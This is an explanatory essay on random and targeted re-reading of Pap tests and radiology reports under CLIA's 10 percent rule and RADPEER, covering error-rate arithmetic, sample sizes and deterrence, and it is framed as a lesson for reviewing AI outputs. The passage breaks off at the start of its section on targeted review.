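# Random re-reading of Pap tests and radiology studies: what it catches, what it misses and what it implies for reviewing AI outputs

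## How Pap tests and radiology studies are read a second time

A second reading is an examination of a medical specimen or image that somebody has already interpreted. Laboratories and hospitals use second readings to correct mistakes before they harm a patient and to learn how often their readers make mistakes. Two kinds have been widely used in the United States for decades. Laboratories must re-examine at least one in ten of the Pap tests that their screeners have read as negative, and many radiologists score a colleague's earlier report when they read a new study of the same patient.

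Nobody has the staff to re-read everything with full care, so laboratories have to choose how to use second readings. They can pick cases at random, pick cases that seem more likely than most to contain an error, give every case a much shorter second look, or wait until a biopsy or cancer diagnosis exposes a mistake and then re-read the patient's earlier tests. People who check the output of AI systems face the same choice with much less past experience to guide them.

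### Reading a Pap test

The Pap test finds abnormal cells on the cervix before they turn into cancer. George Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut described the technique in 1941, and American deaths from invasive cervical cancer fell by 70 percent after its introduction, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Clinicians used to smear the cells they collected straight onto a glass slide, but by 2010 they put them in a vial of liquid first in well over 90 percent of American tests (Paxton 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). The laboratory stains the slide, and a cytotechnologist, a trained screener who is not a doctor, examines it under a microscope field by field.

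If every cell looks normal, the cytotechnologist can report the test as negative without a doctor ever looking at the slide. If anything looks abnormal, or if the cells merely show reaction or repair, the slide goes to a technical supervisor (in practice a pathologist), who must confirm the finding and sign the report. The pathologist can therefore stop a false alarm before the patient hears of it. But a negative slide usually gets only one reading, so a lesion the cytotechnologist overlooks can go unreported. The 10 percent rule reduces this risk by giving some negative slides a second reading.

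Laboratories report what they find in the squamous cells, which cover the outer cervix, on a ladder of grades:

| Result | What the reader saw |
| --- | --- |
| Negative | No abnormal cells |
| ASC-US | Atypical cells of uncertain significance (ASCUS in older papers) |
| ASC-H | Atypical cells, with a high-grade lesion not ruled out |
| LSIL | Low-grade lesion: signs of human papillomavirus (HPV) infection, or mild dysplasia |
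| HSIL | High-grade lesion: moderate or severe dysplasia, or carcinoma in situ |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Cancer cells |

A shorter grading scale covers the glandular cells of the cervical canal and the womb. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, but many low-grade changes go away without treatment. High-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion (HSIL) is the most important grade for screening to catch.

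What counts as a miss depends on the threshold chosen on this scale. CDC advised outside inspectors not to count a "negative" slide as a false negative if a second reader calls it ASC-US, but accepted that a laboratory checking its own work might. The annual statistics that federal rules require from each laboratory count a changed negative only if the new result is LSIL or worse. The same slides can therefore give a laboratory a high error rate under one definition and a low one under another, so an error rate is close to useless unless its threshold is stated.

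A false negative can also start outside the laboratory. The clinician may have missed the lesion with the brush, or the abnormal cells may never have reached the slide. CDC calls this a sampling false negative. Re-reading can't correct it, because a slide without abnormal cells looks the same whether the cervix is healthy or the sample was poor. In a laboratory false negative, the abnormal cells are on the slide, but the screener overlooked them or mistook them for something harmless. Cells are easier to overlook when there are only a few or when blood and inflammation hide them.

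Radiologists make the same distinction between failures of search and failures of interpretation. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, a study of scans taken before the patients' diagnosis, sorted misses into perceptual errors, where the reader did not see the abnormality, and cognitive errors, where the reader saw it and misread it. It also allowed for technical limits of the scan and for failures of communication or follow-up. A second reader has a decent chance of finding something that the first overlooked. But if the cells are ambiguous, a second reader with the same training may well judge them the same way.

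Missing a lesion once is usually not catastrophic, because cervical cancer develops slowly and women come back for further tests. CDC calculated that a laboratory that misses a quarter of abnormal slides has about a 1.6 percent chance (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25) of missing a lesion three years in a row. That figure is optimistic because it treats the three tests as independent, when a small lesion in an awkward spot may shed few cells every year.

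### "Pap mills" and the law of 1988

The American rules grew out of a scandal over how quickly laboratories read Pap tests. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article headlined "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush", which Paxton credits with opening the way to federal regulation. Some laboratories paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress held hearings and, on 31 October 1988, enacted the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (CLIA).

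The Office of Inspector General of the federal health department recorded that Congress and the press were questioning employee drug tests, cholesterol measurements and AIDS antibody tests as well as Pap tests. But *General Program Description*, a federal account of the programme, attributes both the law and cytology's separate rules to problems in cytology laboratories.

In a case from early 1989, federal inspectors re-read 1,200 randomly selected specimens from Central Pathology Services, the largest Pap laboratory in Southern California, which handled about 2,600 tests a day. They judged 45 of them, nearly 4 percent, to be misread, and the government cut the laboratory off from public insurance payments, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*. The 45 included false alarms as well as missed cancers, so the figure cannot be compared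 directly with counts of lesions missed in tests read as negative. The company took the 45 cases to an independent laboratory, which disagreed with the inspectors. "This is a very subjective business," the company's spokesman said. He had an interest in saying so, but the problem is real, because when two readings differ, somebody has to decide which is right.

### The 10 percent rule

A US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires each laboratory to review slides from at least 10 percent of the gynecologic cases that its cytotechnologists or general supervisors have interpreted as negative. The reviewer must be a technical supervisor, a general supervisor or a cytotechnologist with enough experience.

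The laboratory must select cases at random from its total caseload, and the selection must include patients whom the available information identifies as having a higher than average probability of developing cervical cancer. These requirements can conflict, because a simple random sample includes high-risk patients only in proportion to their numbers, and adding more of them means the sample is no longer a simple random one. The conflict matters little for catching errors, but CDC points out that only a random review can measure a laboratory's false-negative rate or support a comparison between laboratories. A laboratory that adds high-risk patients therefore needs to record them separately from the random sample.

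The reviewer must finish before the laboratory reports the result, so if the review changes a result, the doctor receives only the corrected one. The Pap review is therefore a safety check for the women whose slides are included, but it does not directly help the other 90 percent.

Under federal guidance for inspectors, though not in the regulation itself, a laboratory's procedure should ensure that screeners do not know which slides will be reviewed. A screener who knew could take special care over those slides, and the sample would then overstate how carefully the rest were screened.

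Besides the 10 percent review, the laboratory must re-examine a patient's negative slides from the previous five years if she is found to have HSIL or cancer. It must also compare each cytotechnologist's reviewed cases with the laboratory's overall figures and explain any deviation.

The same section bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or from examining 100 in less than an eight-hour working day. Part-time screeners get a proportional allowance, so four hours at the microscope permits 50 slides. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a performance target. The technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on the results of the 10 percent review, and reassess it every six months. The personal limits seem to have little effect in practice. Robert Bredt, an accreditation official whom Paxton interviewed, estimated that 95 to 99 percent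 of cytotechnologists had theirs set at the maximum. In the same article, the cytopathologist Ann Moriarty said that nobody had rigorously determined the original numbers.

States can be stricter. New York has long capped gynecologic slides at 80 a day, with up to 96 for screeners whose laboratory director attests to their accuracy. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of proposed revisions from August, would raise the cap to 100 for everyone and delete the exemption. The state's own 10 percent re-examination would not change. A pathologist who screens slides alone is exempt from the federal 10 percent review because, as Moriarty told Paxton, it would just be pathologists looking at their own cases. New York still asks these pathologists to verify their negatives, for instance by exchanging slides with a colleague.

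The federal review's 10 percent requirement, random selection, timing and slide limit are the same as in the 2003 text. The government last amended the cytology section on 28 December 2023, when a broader rule changed a cross-reference to the qualifications of technical supervisors. CMS, the Medicare agency that enforces CLIA, says that rule dealt with fees, personnel, sanctions and tissue-matching tests.

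Primary HPV screening has changed which Pap slides laboratories read. The laboratory tests for the virus first and typically reads a Pap slide only if that test is positive. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reported new national recommendations that make this the preferred approach for most women aged 30 to 65. The federal rule on the 10 percent review does not mention HPV testing, although a positive test would seem to be clearly the kind of "available patient information" that marks a woman as high-risk. The College of American Pathologists accredits many laboratories, and its checklist now states that the rescreened 10 percent of each cytotechnologist's negatives should include cases sent on from primary HPV testing, according to CAP Today, the College's magazine. Some laboratories go further and re-read every negative Pap test from a woman who tested positive for HPV.

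The College wants laboratories to keep the routine statistics for those referred slides separate, because women who have already tested positive will have more lesions, which would distort a laboratory's figures. In its 2021 survey, only 9.6 percent of laboratories reported reading such slides. If laboratories adopt the new recommendations, that share should grow, and error rates from the years when nearly every slide came from general screening will become a less reliable guide to what a second reader can expect to find.

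### Scoring a colleague's report with RADPEER

In radiology, unlike in Pap testing, one radiologist typically reads a study and signs the report whether the result is normal or not. The best-known American system for checking those reports is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) developed in 2002 and 2003. By the 2016 revision, more than 18,000 radiologists in over 1,100 groups had taken part, according to Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*.

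Suppose a man has a chest CT in March and another in October. The radiologist who reads the October scan will look at the March images and report anyway to see what has changed, and in doing so will form an opinion on whether the March report was right. In RADPEER, the radiologist records that opinion as a score and submits it through a secure website. According to ACR's *RADPEER* page, this takes no additional interpretation. ACR knows each radiologist only by a number that the radiologist's group has assigned, and Virginia law protects the RADPEER reports as confidential peer review.

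The original scale had four points. The revision of 2016 cut it to three:

| Score | Original scale | Scale since 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agrees with the report | Agrees with the report |
| 2 | Error, in a diagnosis that readers do not usually make | Discrepancy that is an understandable miss |
| 3 | Error, in a diagnosis that readers should usually make | Discrepancy in a finding that readers should make most of the time |
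| 4 | Error, in a diagnosis that readers should almost always make | (no longer used) |

Both scales grade how excusable an error was, not how much harm it did. Missing a faint early cancer that most radiologists would have overlooked scores a 2, and missing an obvious but harmless cyst could score a 3. The College later added a letter for clinical importance, as Diagnostic Imaging reported while the four-point scale was still in use. In the version ACR now describes, a reviewer who gives a 2 or a 3 can add "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically or "b" if it is likely to. The scores 2b and 3b together come closest to a significant miss, meaning an error that would have changed the patient's care.

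Older studies did not have the letters, so they used the numbers to judge clinical significance. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study that added a score of 0 for praise, counted scores of 3 and 4 as clinically significant. Because earlier papers used differing terms, it counted a score of 2 as both "concordant" and "discrepant". Anyone comparing published discrepancy rates first needs to check whether each study counted 2s as discrepant.

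RADPEER is only loosely random, though people often describe it as random review. In its basic form, a report can be scored only if the patient returns for another study of the same part of the body. Patients who return are not typical, because many are being followed for a known illness. If a scan is read as normal and the patient never comes back, the report never enters the pool, even if the scan showed a tumour. The reviewer also chooses which eligible reports to score, although some departments use software that selects cases at random, as Diagnostic Imaging described. The reviewer can see the newer images too, so a shadow that was barely visible in March looks obvious next to the mass it had become by October. Basic RADPEER review also happens much later than the Pap review. In this example, the patient's doctors have been acting on the March report for seven months by the time anyone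 scores it.

Radiology groups do not have to use RADPEER. The American College of Radiology (ACR) requires some form of peer review from the facilities it accredits for CT, MRI, ultrasound and nuclear medicine, but they can buy other products or build their own. ACR is also preparing to replace RADPEER with RADPEER QI, which will combine scoring with peer learning. In peer learning, radiologists gather errors from any source and discuss them as a group without giving scores. In July 2026, ACR said it would release RADPEER QI that summer; the product page lists it as "coming soon".

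### Counting what a second reading catches

Studies of second reading report several different numbers, and readers easily mistake one for another.

Yield is the share of re-read cases whose result changes. If a laboratory re-reads 10,000 negative slides and changes 15 of them, the yield is 0.15 percent. Many papers report yield, probably because it is easy to measure, but it can be low either because the first readers were very good or because the second readers were poor.

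The false-negative rate is the share of truly abnormal cases that a reader calls negative. CDC gives the formula FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number of false negatives and TP is the number of true positives found in the first screening. In its example, a laboratory screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal ones, and a full re-reading of the other 980 finds five more. The false-negative rate is 5 / (5 + 20), or 20 percent, while the yield of the re-reading is 5 in 980, or about half a percent. A laboratory that wanted to reassure the public would quote the yield, though both figures describe the same work. CDC put the lowest achievable false-negative rate for manual screening at about 5 percent and treated anything above 20 percent as a possible sign of trouble.

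Reviewer sensitivity is the share of errors in the re-read cases that the second reader finds. In its example, CDC implicitly assumes a sensitivity of 100 percent, meaning that the re-reading found every abnormal slide.

Enrichment is the error rate among the selected cases divided by the error rate among all cases. Random selection has an enrichment of 1 on average. If a rule selects slides that are five times as likely as average to contain a missed lesion, its enrichment is 5.

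These combine into a simple product:

errors caught = errors present × share re-read × enrichment × reviewer sensitivity

A hypothetical laboratory has 100,000 slides that were read as negative, 500 of them wrongly. If it re-reads a random 10 percent, those 10,000 slides will include about 50 of the misses. Reviewers who find 30 percent of the misses they re-read will catch about 15. The laboratory will report the other 485 as negative, of which reviewers will have missed about 35 and nobody will have re-read about 450. Suppose the laboratory instead picks its 10,000 slides by a rule with an enrichment of 5, meaning that misses are five times as common among the selected slides as among all the slides. The selected slides will then include about 250 misses, and the same reviewers will catch about 75.

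At the legal maximum of 100 slides a day, one cytotechnologist needs at least 100 full working days to do 10,000 second readings, whether the slides are selected at random or targeted. Random selection takes nearly seven days of work for each error caught, and targeted selection takes a little over one.

Enrichment has a ceiling, because the selected slides cannot contain more errors than exist. A rule that selects 10 percent of the slides can reach an enrichment of at most 10, which means the selection includes all 500 misses. The reviewers would still catch only 150 of them. Re-reading all 100,000 slides at the same sensitivity would also catch 150, but would take ten times the work. Once the selection includes every miss, only higher reviewer sensitivity can increase the number caught.

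Looking briefly at every slide raises the share re-read to 100 percent but is less sensitive than a full reading. At 100 slides in eight hours, a full reading takes just under five minutes, so 10,000 full readings take about 800 hours. Looking at all 100,000 slides for 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours. For roughly the same time, the brief look does better than random review if it finds more than 3 percent of the errors, and better than the targeted review above if it finds more than 15 percent.

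The formula assumes that its terms are independent, but they may not be. A targeting rule might pick out slides with unusually obvious or unusually subtle errors, and a reviewer who knows that a slide is suspect may look harder at it. The 30 percent and the enrichment of 5 are also made up, and only measurement can show whether real programmes come close to them.

When reviewers miss abnormal slides, the laboratory also underestimates its false-negative rate. Suppose the first screening at the invented laboratory correctly flagged 2,000 abnormal slides and missed 500. Its true false-negative rate is then 500 in 2,500, or 20 percent, the level at which CDC would begin to worry. But the laboratory knows only that rescreening a 10 percent random sample turned up 15 misses. It multiplies by ten, estimates 150 misses in all, and calculates a rate of 150 in 2,150, or 7 percent, which looks close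 to the best that manual screening can do.

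## The case for random review: an unbiased measure and a deterrent

A random tenth of a laboratory's negative slides will contain only about a tenth of its missed lesions, so random review is a weak way of correcting errors. Its defenders value it mainly because it lets a laboratory or radiology department estimate how often its readers make mistakes, and because it may make them more careful, since they know a colleague could check any of their cases.

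### Why chance should pick the cases

Random review gives an unbiased measure because every case has the same chance of selection. If a colleague re-reads a random 1,000 negative slides and changes five, the laboratory can expect the same kind of re-reading to change about 0.5 percent of all its negatives. That inference fails if someone picked the slides because they looked risky.

CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a table of rescreening studies attached to the 1997 report, includes three results that Inhorn and Shalkham reported from one state laboratory. Second readers changed 0.7 percent of the negatives in a random sample, 1.5 percent of those from a high-risk group of patients, and 13.6 percent of the earlier negatives of women whose later Pap tests showed a high-grade lesion or cancer. In all three groups, a negative counted as changed if the new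 result was ASCUS or worse. The last figure is nearly 20 times the first, and a newspaper that reported it could make an ordinary laboratory look very bad. CDC found published "false-negative rates" from under 1 percent to 93 percent, partly because some studies covered high-risk women and others mislabeled the share of negatives changed as a false-negative rate.

Random selection also makes it possible to compare readers. If a supervisor re-reads only suspicious cases, a screener who happens to receive more of them will seem to make more mistakes. A random sample of each screener's negatives avoids this if the screeners receive similar slides. If they don't, the false-negative rate is a fairer comparison than the yield, because it divides a screener's misses by the number of abnormal slides the screener had to find. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes a routine version of this work,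 in which a laboratory cross-tabulates each cytotechnologist's results against the second reader's, looks for people who tend to call abnormal slides negative, and retrieves those slides for teaching.

Readers also cannot predict which cases a random check will include. If a laboratory re-read only the negatives from women with a previous abnormal test, its screeners would soon learn the rule and could rush through the other slides.

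In 1994 Krieger and Naryshkin made the case for random review in cytology, using data from large and small laboratories. They described the method as "practical and effective" for both in the full title of their paper, *Random rescreening of cytologic smears*. Federal inspectors also used random review in the 1990s to find failing laboratories. According to CDC, the Medicare agency sent contractors to re-read randomly selected specimens, including some from every cytotechnologist and pathologist in the laboratory. The contractors read at least 0.1 percent of a year's volume and never fewer than 100 specimens. They counted discrepancies that might harm a patient, such as a high- or low-grade lesion reported as negative, and could extend the review if they found too many. Between 1992 and 1994 the agency closed 10 laboratories, less than 1 percent of those it had certified.

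CDC added the condition that the second reader should screen the slide in the ordinary way, field by field, and not search it exhaustively. An exhaustive search would find more abnormal cells, but the first reader would then be measured against a standard that nobody meets in routine work.

### What random re-reading finds in Pap tests

Three studies in CDC's table used purely random samples: those by Krieger and Naryshkin, by Inhorn and Shalkham, and by Tabbara and Sidawy, who studied the 10 percent review at a university teaching laboratory. In all three, a negative result counted as changed if the new result was ASCUS or worse.

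| Laboratory | Slides re-read | Negatives changed | False-negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University teaching laboratory (Tabbara and Sidawy) | 2,124 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| State laboratory (Inhorn and Shalkham) | not given | 0.7% | 9.0–11.7% |
| Large independent laboratory (Krieger and Naryshkin) | at least 1 million, over 15 years | 0.3–0.7% | 4–11% |
| Community hospital (Krieger and Naryshkin) | not given | not given | 0–17%, by quarter |

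(CDC's table prints the community hospital's range in the column for changed slides. A random sample in which 17 percent of the negatives changed would be extraordinary, so it is almost certainly a false-negative rate.)

These reviewers changed the result on between one slide in 500 and one in about 140. At 100 slides a day, a full-time reviewer would change one result every day and a half to a week, and some of those changes would only be to ASCUS. That is a lot of work for a small correction. *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* reported similar results from a nine-month study. Reviewers re-read 3,097 of 31,914 slides and disagreed with the first result on 29 of them, or 0.9 percent. The paper attributed only seven of the 29 to errors in the original report, and two to errors by the second reader. Its subtitle still calls the scheme worthwhile, but Utagawa,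 Shirata and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* that the 10 percent review "did not offer significant results".

One laboratory claimed a far higher yield before the federal rule existed. Cancer Screening Services in North Hollywood, which processed 855,000 Pap tests in a year, had supervisors re-read 10 percent of each screener's normal slides every day. Its president said in 1988 that this had shown 5 to 6 percent of the "normal" slides to be misread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*. That is at least seven times the yield in any of the random samples above. She gave no threshold, and we don't know from the article how the supervisors picked the slides, so the figure may include trivial changes. It could also be accurate for a high-volume laboratory at that time.

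The lowest figure in the table, Tabbara and Sidawy's false-negative rate of 1.6 percent, is also suspect, because it is well below the 5 percent that CDC considered the best that manual screening could do. The second reader, a doctor training in cytopathology, probably overlooked some of the same lesions as the laboratory's screeners, though the screeners may simply have been superb. The problem is widespread. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* notes that most American laboratories report, based on rescreening, that they find well over 95 percent of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80 percent.

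Random selection removes bias from the choice of cases to re-read, but not from the re-reading itself. The remaining bias distorts the estimate of a laboratory's overall error rate much more than it distorts comparisons within the laboratory. If second readers overlook half of every screener's misses, each screener's count of misses is half what it should be, but the screeners' ranking stays the same.

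A case from Rhode Island shows how much trouble a badly chosen sample can cause. In 1993 a federal survey found substantial deficiencies in the cytology laboratory at Newport Hospital. The hospital temporarily closed the laboratory and had almost 30,000 slides re-read. CDC reports that the re-reading showed the laboratory had been correct 99.4 percent of the time. CDC's table also includes two results from a paper about the same hospital. Re-reading changed 3.4 percent of a batch of about 200 slides from negative to a low-grade lesion or worse, but only 0.48 percent of a second set of 19,623. The small batch mixed random slides with old slides from women who had since received a high-grade or cancer result, which explains at least some of the difference. The 0.48 percent is unremarkable, since CDC expected re-reading to change just under 1 percent of negatives, or fewer, in this way.

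### What it finds in radiology

RADPEER's founders wanted a measure that would add almost no work for radiologists. James Borgstede, first author of the 2004 study of the RADPEER pilot, and a colleague at the American College of Radiology explained the reasoning in *Quality care and safety know no borders* (Borgstede and Wilcox, 2007). They argued that "a peer review event has occurred" as soon as a radiologist compares a new scan with the previous report. Radiologists can use the scores to compare themselves with their peers and study the areas where they do badly. Borgstede and Wilcox also had in mind the public, insurers, the certifying board and the government, which all wanted evidence that radiologists were competent in daily practice.

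Disagreement rates are fairly consistent across studies. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* collected six earlier sets of results in which reviewers disagreed with between 2.9 and 4.4 percent of reports. Borgstede's 2004 study found 3.7 percent, and the College's 2009 white paper found 2.9 percent. Most of these disagreements were scores of 2, for misses that a competent radiologist might well make. Scores of 3 or 4 made up only 0.8 percent in Borgstede's study and 0.4 percent in the white paper. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a day-to-day error rate of 3 to 5 percent, which is close to the RADPEER total, but it also cites an average of 30 percent from retrospective studies. Part of the gap arises because research sets tend to contain many more abnormal scans than a normal day's work.

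The workstation pilot, which ran at outpatient clinics in Alberta, came closer to a random sample than basic RADPEER. Software picked a patient whose new images a radiologist was about to report, then searched for a suitable earlier study that another radiologist had reported. The reviewers scored 1,705 studies and recorded 12 disagreements. Ten of the disagreements (0.6 percent of the studies) received a score of 3 or 4, which was counted as clinically significant, and a committee later agreed that all ten were errors.

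Some of the errors counted as "clinically significant" seem minor, such as an old fracture of the spine, a horseshoe kidney that was visible on a bone scan and a stable calcified spot on a shoulder blade. Others could easily matter to the patient, such as reduced blood flow to the heart and a small cyst in the pancreas. The authors point out that the shoulder blade and heart findings "would clearly differ in clinical importance". The yield of significant misses was therefore probably below 0.6 percent.

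Even this sample became less random after the software drew it, because the reviewers left 24 percent of their assigned cases unscored. Four of the ten reviewers completed fewer than two-thirds of theirs. Some cases could not be scored, for instance because the old images were missing. But the authors suspect that RADPEER users skip the most complex cases when they are busy. If that happened here, the sample would have lost the cases most likely to contain errors.

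In the studies that the pilot collected, rates of serious discrepancies were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 percent, or one in every 125 to 500 reviews. (The paper says 125 to 200, which looks like a slip.) Whether that is worth the effort depends on how long a review takes. *Radiology*, an article in the trade magazine PSQH, agrees with the founders that RADPEER adds little work because it fits into the normal routine, but also says that it lacks a statistically valid sample. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, however, estimates that reviewing 5 percent of just five types of examination would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year. The founders' argument is strongest if the reviewer would have studied the old images just as carefully anyway.

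### How many cases it takes to judge a reader

Serious errors are rare, so even large samples contain few of them. The workstation pilot found ten in 1,705 reviews, a rate of 0.6 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.1 percent. The true rate could plausibly have been half the estimate or nearly double it. Tabbara and Sidawy's 0.2 percent of 2,124 slides is about four slides, which gives an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.5 percent, a tenfold range.

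If reviewers find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose that rate is p and a colleague re-reads n cases. The chance that none of them contains an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so if reviewers find no errors in n cases, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The upper limit is 1 percent after 300 cases without an error and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

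The workstation pilot found no disagreements in 385 mammograms. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/385, or 0.8 percent, for the true rate, and the slightly more cautious method used in the pilot gives 1.0 percent. In the original RADPEER pilot, the rate of serious discrepancies in mammography was 0.1 percent. The workstation result is therefore consistent with a practice as good as RADPEER's pilot sites or several times worse.

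The same arithmetic applies to the federal surveys of Pap laboratories, which check at least 100 specimens. A survey of 100 could identify a terrible laboratory but could easily pass a mediocre one. If it finds no errors, that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3 percent. A laboratory that misreads 2 percent of its specimens has a 13 percent chance of having no errors in the sample. At 4 percent, about the rate inspectors alleged at Central Pathology Services, the chance is 2 percent.

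Judging an individual reader is harder. For example, a sound radiologist might make a serious error in 1 percent of cases and a weaker colleague in 2 percent. The department wants a rule that flags anyone whose reviewed cases contain more than a certain number of errors. The table shows how well such rules work if reviewers find and report every error.

| Cases reviewed per reader | Error rates to tell apart | Flag a reader with at least | Sound readers wrongly flagged | Weaker readers correctly flagged |
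| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% and 10% | 4 errors | 2% | 99% |
| 200 | 1% and 2% | 5 errors | 5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1% and 2% | 16 errors | 5% | 85% |

After 1,000 reviews, the sound reader will have about 10 errors on average and the weaker one about 20, so a threshold of 16 separates them reasonably well. After 200 reviews, the averages are only two and four, and chance can easily hide the difference. In a department of 50 radiologists, two of whom have the higher error rate, the rule applied after 200 reviews each would on average flag two or three of the 48 sound readers and fewer than one of the two weaker ones, so most of those called in for a difficult conversation would be sound readers.

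A rule's power is the share of weaker readers it correctly flags, and *Sample Size Estimation* (2003), a guide for radiology researchers, stresses how closely power depends on the number of cases. The calculation above assumes that the department already knows what a normal error rate is. Comparing two radiologists directly takes more cases, because chance affects both counts. At the usual research standard (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent power), each would need about 2,300 reviews.

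Few radiologists have had that many cases reviewed in a year. In the RADPEER pilot, fewer than 10 percent of participants completed more than 200 reviews. The workstation pilot's 1,705 reviews averaged about 30 for each of its 57 main readers over roughly half a year. Later programmes reviewed more cases. In Diagnostic Imaging's *The Future of Radiology Peer Review* (2014), Robert Pyatt, who chaired the RADPEER committee, put the average at three to four reviews a day per physician. Over 220 working days that is 660 to 880 reviews, and the six a day expected at Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania would make 1,320. A busy programme can therefore distinguish a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate in about a year, if radiologists meet their quotas and report what they see.

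Reviewers also differ in how they score. In Borgstede's study, the share of cases scored 2 ranged from 0 to 7.3 percent among radiologists at the same institution. A radiologist whose work mostly goes to a strict reviewer will look worse than one with a lenient reviewer, and a larger sample does not correct this. Departments could reduce the problem by choosing reviewers at random as well as cases.

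Pyatt's example of a problem was a doctor who misses findings 10 percent of the time when everybody else misses them 1 percent of the time. The first row of the table shows that 100 random reviews would almost certainly expose that doctor. I think random review of individuals works best in cases like this, because reviewers don't need a theory about what kind of mistake the doctor makes. Pyatt advised against relying on random review alone and also wanted doctors to bring him suspected errors.

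The numbers are better for Pap screening. A cytotechnologist who reports 20,000 negatives a year will have at least 2,000 of them re-read under the 10 percent rule. If 0.5 percent of a typical screener's negatives are wrong, that sample will contain about 10 misses, compared with about 20 for a weaker screener who is wrong on 1 percent (last row of the table). Those counts are enough to judge a screener each year, but only if the second reader spots nearly all of the misses.

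Small laboratories cannot do this. The swing from 0 to 17 percent at Krieger and Naryshkin's community hospital could reflect a difference of one missed case rather than a change in the screeners' performance. If a quarter's sample represents six abnormal cases and the screeners found five, the false-negative rate is one in six, or 17 percent. If they find all six the next quarter, the rate is zero. A laboratory of that size has to pool several years of results to get a meaningful rate.

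### Does the chance of a check make readers more careful?

Random review could deter carelessness even in the cases that nobody re-reads. If 10 percent of slides are re-read, each missed lesion has only a one in ten chance of a second look, but a careless screener who misses 20 in a year has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one will be in the sample. If being caught is unpleasant enough, the screener has a reason to slow down on every slide, so the review could prevent many errors even if it catches very few.

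The threat of review should reduce mistakes caused by rushing more than oversights such as missing five odd cells behind a patch of blood, because people choose how fast they work. In the 1980s many American screeners had strong reasons to work too fast. The president of the California Association of Cytotechnologists told the Los Angeles Times that about 150 screeners in the Los Angeles area held two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. Of the extra pay he said, "it's hard to say no". A credible threat of detection might have slowed them down, though a cap on daily slides would do so more directly.

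There is little direct evidence that sampling makes readers more careful. The rescreening studies in CDC's table measure the errors that second readers found, but they do not compare people who expected a review with people who did not. In radiology, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* said in 2013 that researchers still needed to find out whether peer review improves later performance. In the paper's survey, 26 percent of the radiologists said that reviews had prompted them to read up on a subject or attend a course. That suggests some people learn from feedback, but it is self-reported, and learning from a mistake after a colleague points it out is different from taking more care in advance.

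Cancer Screening Services provides a small piece of evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Its screeners knew that a supervisor would re-read a tenth of their normal slides every day, yet according to the laboratory's president they still misread 5 or 6 percent. They might have misread 10 percent without the review, but we can't tell from a single laboratory with no comparison group.

Deterrence also requires consequences, which are often mild. The 10 percent review is supposed to influence each screener's personal slide limit, yet nearly all limits are set at the legal maximum. RADPEER was designed for confidential self-improvement. At Hershey, radiologists received a few hundred dollars twice a year for completing their quota of reviews of colleagues' work, not for reading accurately themselves.

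The threat was more serious for whole laboratories. Federal sanctions ranged from a supervised plan of correction to fines, loss of Medicare payments and closure, and CDC states that they were meant to deter bad practice. In each fiscal year after 1989 the government sanctioned between 7.3 and 22.2 percent of cytology laboratories, a risk that owners could hardly ignore. But we can't tell from these figures whether the sanctions made other laboratories screen more carefully. A proper test would vary the announced rate of review between otherwise similar groups of readers, slip known abnormal slides into their ordinary work and count how many each group missed.

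*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) used a simulation to estimate the benefit of more accurate Pap test reading. It combined David Eddy's published model of how cervical lesions develop and how screening finds them with a model of women who skip the test because it costs more. Cutting the false-negative rate from 15 to 5 percent would prevent 66 invasive cancers for every 100,000 average-risk women screened. Under moderate assumptions about price, that number fell to 11, because stricter quality control made the test more expensive and some women stopped having it. Across the full range of assumptions, the 1988 rules could greatly reduce or greatly increase the number of cancers, with uninsured and high-risk women affected most.

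The simulation covered the proposed rules as a package, including proficiency tests for screeners, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of the 10 percent review alone. It also assumed the drop in errors, so it is not evidence that review, or the fear of it, would reduce them. The paper called for the government to delay the rules until there was better data on the actual false-negative rate. Later random samples did not settle the matter. There was less room for improvement than the simulation assumed if the true rate was near the 4 to 11 percent at Krieger and Naryshkin's large laboratory, and more if it was nearer the 20 percent implied by blinded studies.

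## The case for re-reading the cases most likely to be wrong

A reviewer who re-reads a random sample spends nearly all their time on cases that the first reader got right. Supporters of targeted review think this wastes the time of a skilled reader, who could be re-reading the cases most likely to contain a mistake.

Targeting can work because misses pile up where disease is common. Suppose a share p of a clinic's slides are abnormal, and a cytotechnologist misses a share m of those and never raises a false alarm. The share of the clinic's negative results that are wrong is then

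pm / (pm + 1 − p)

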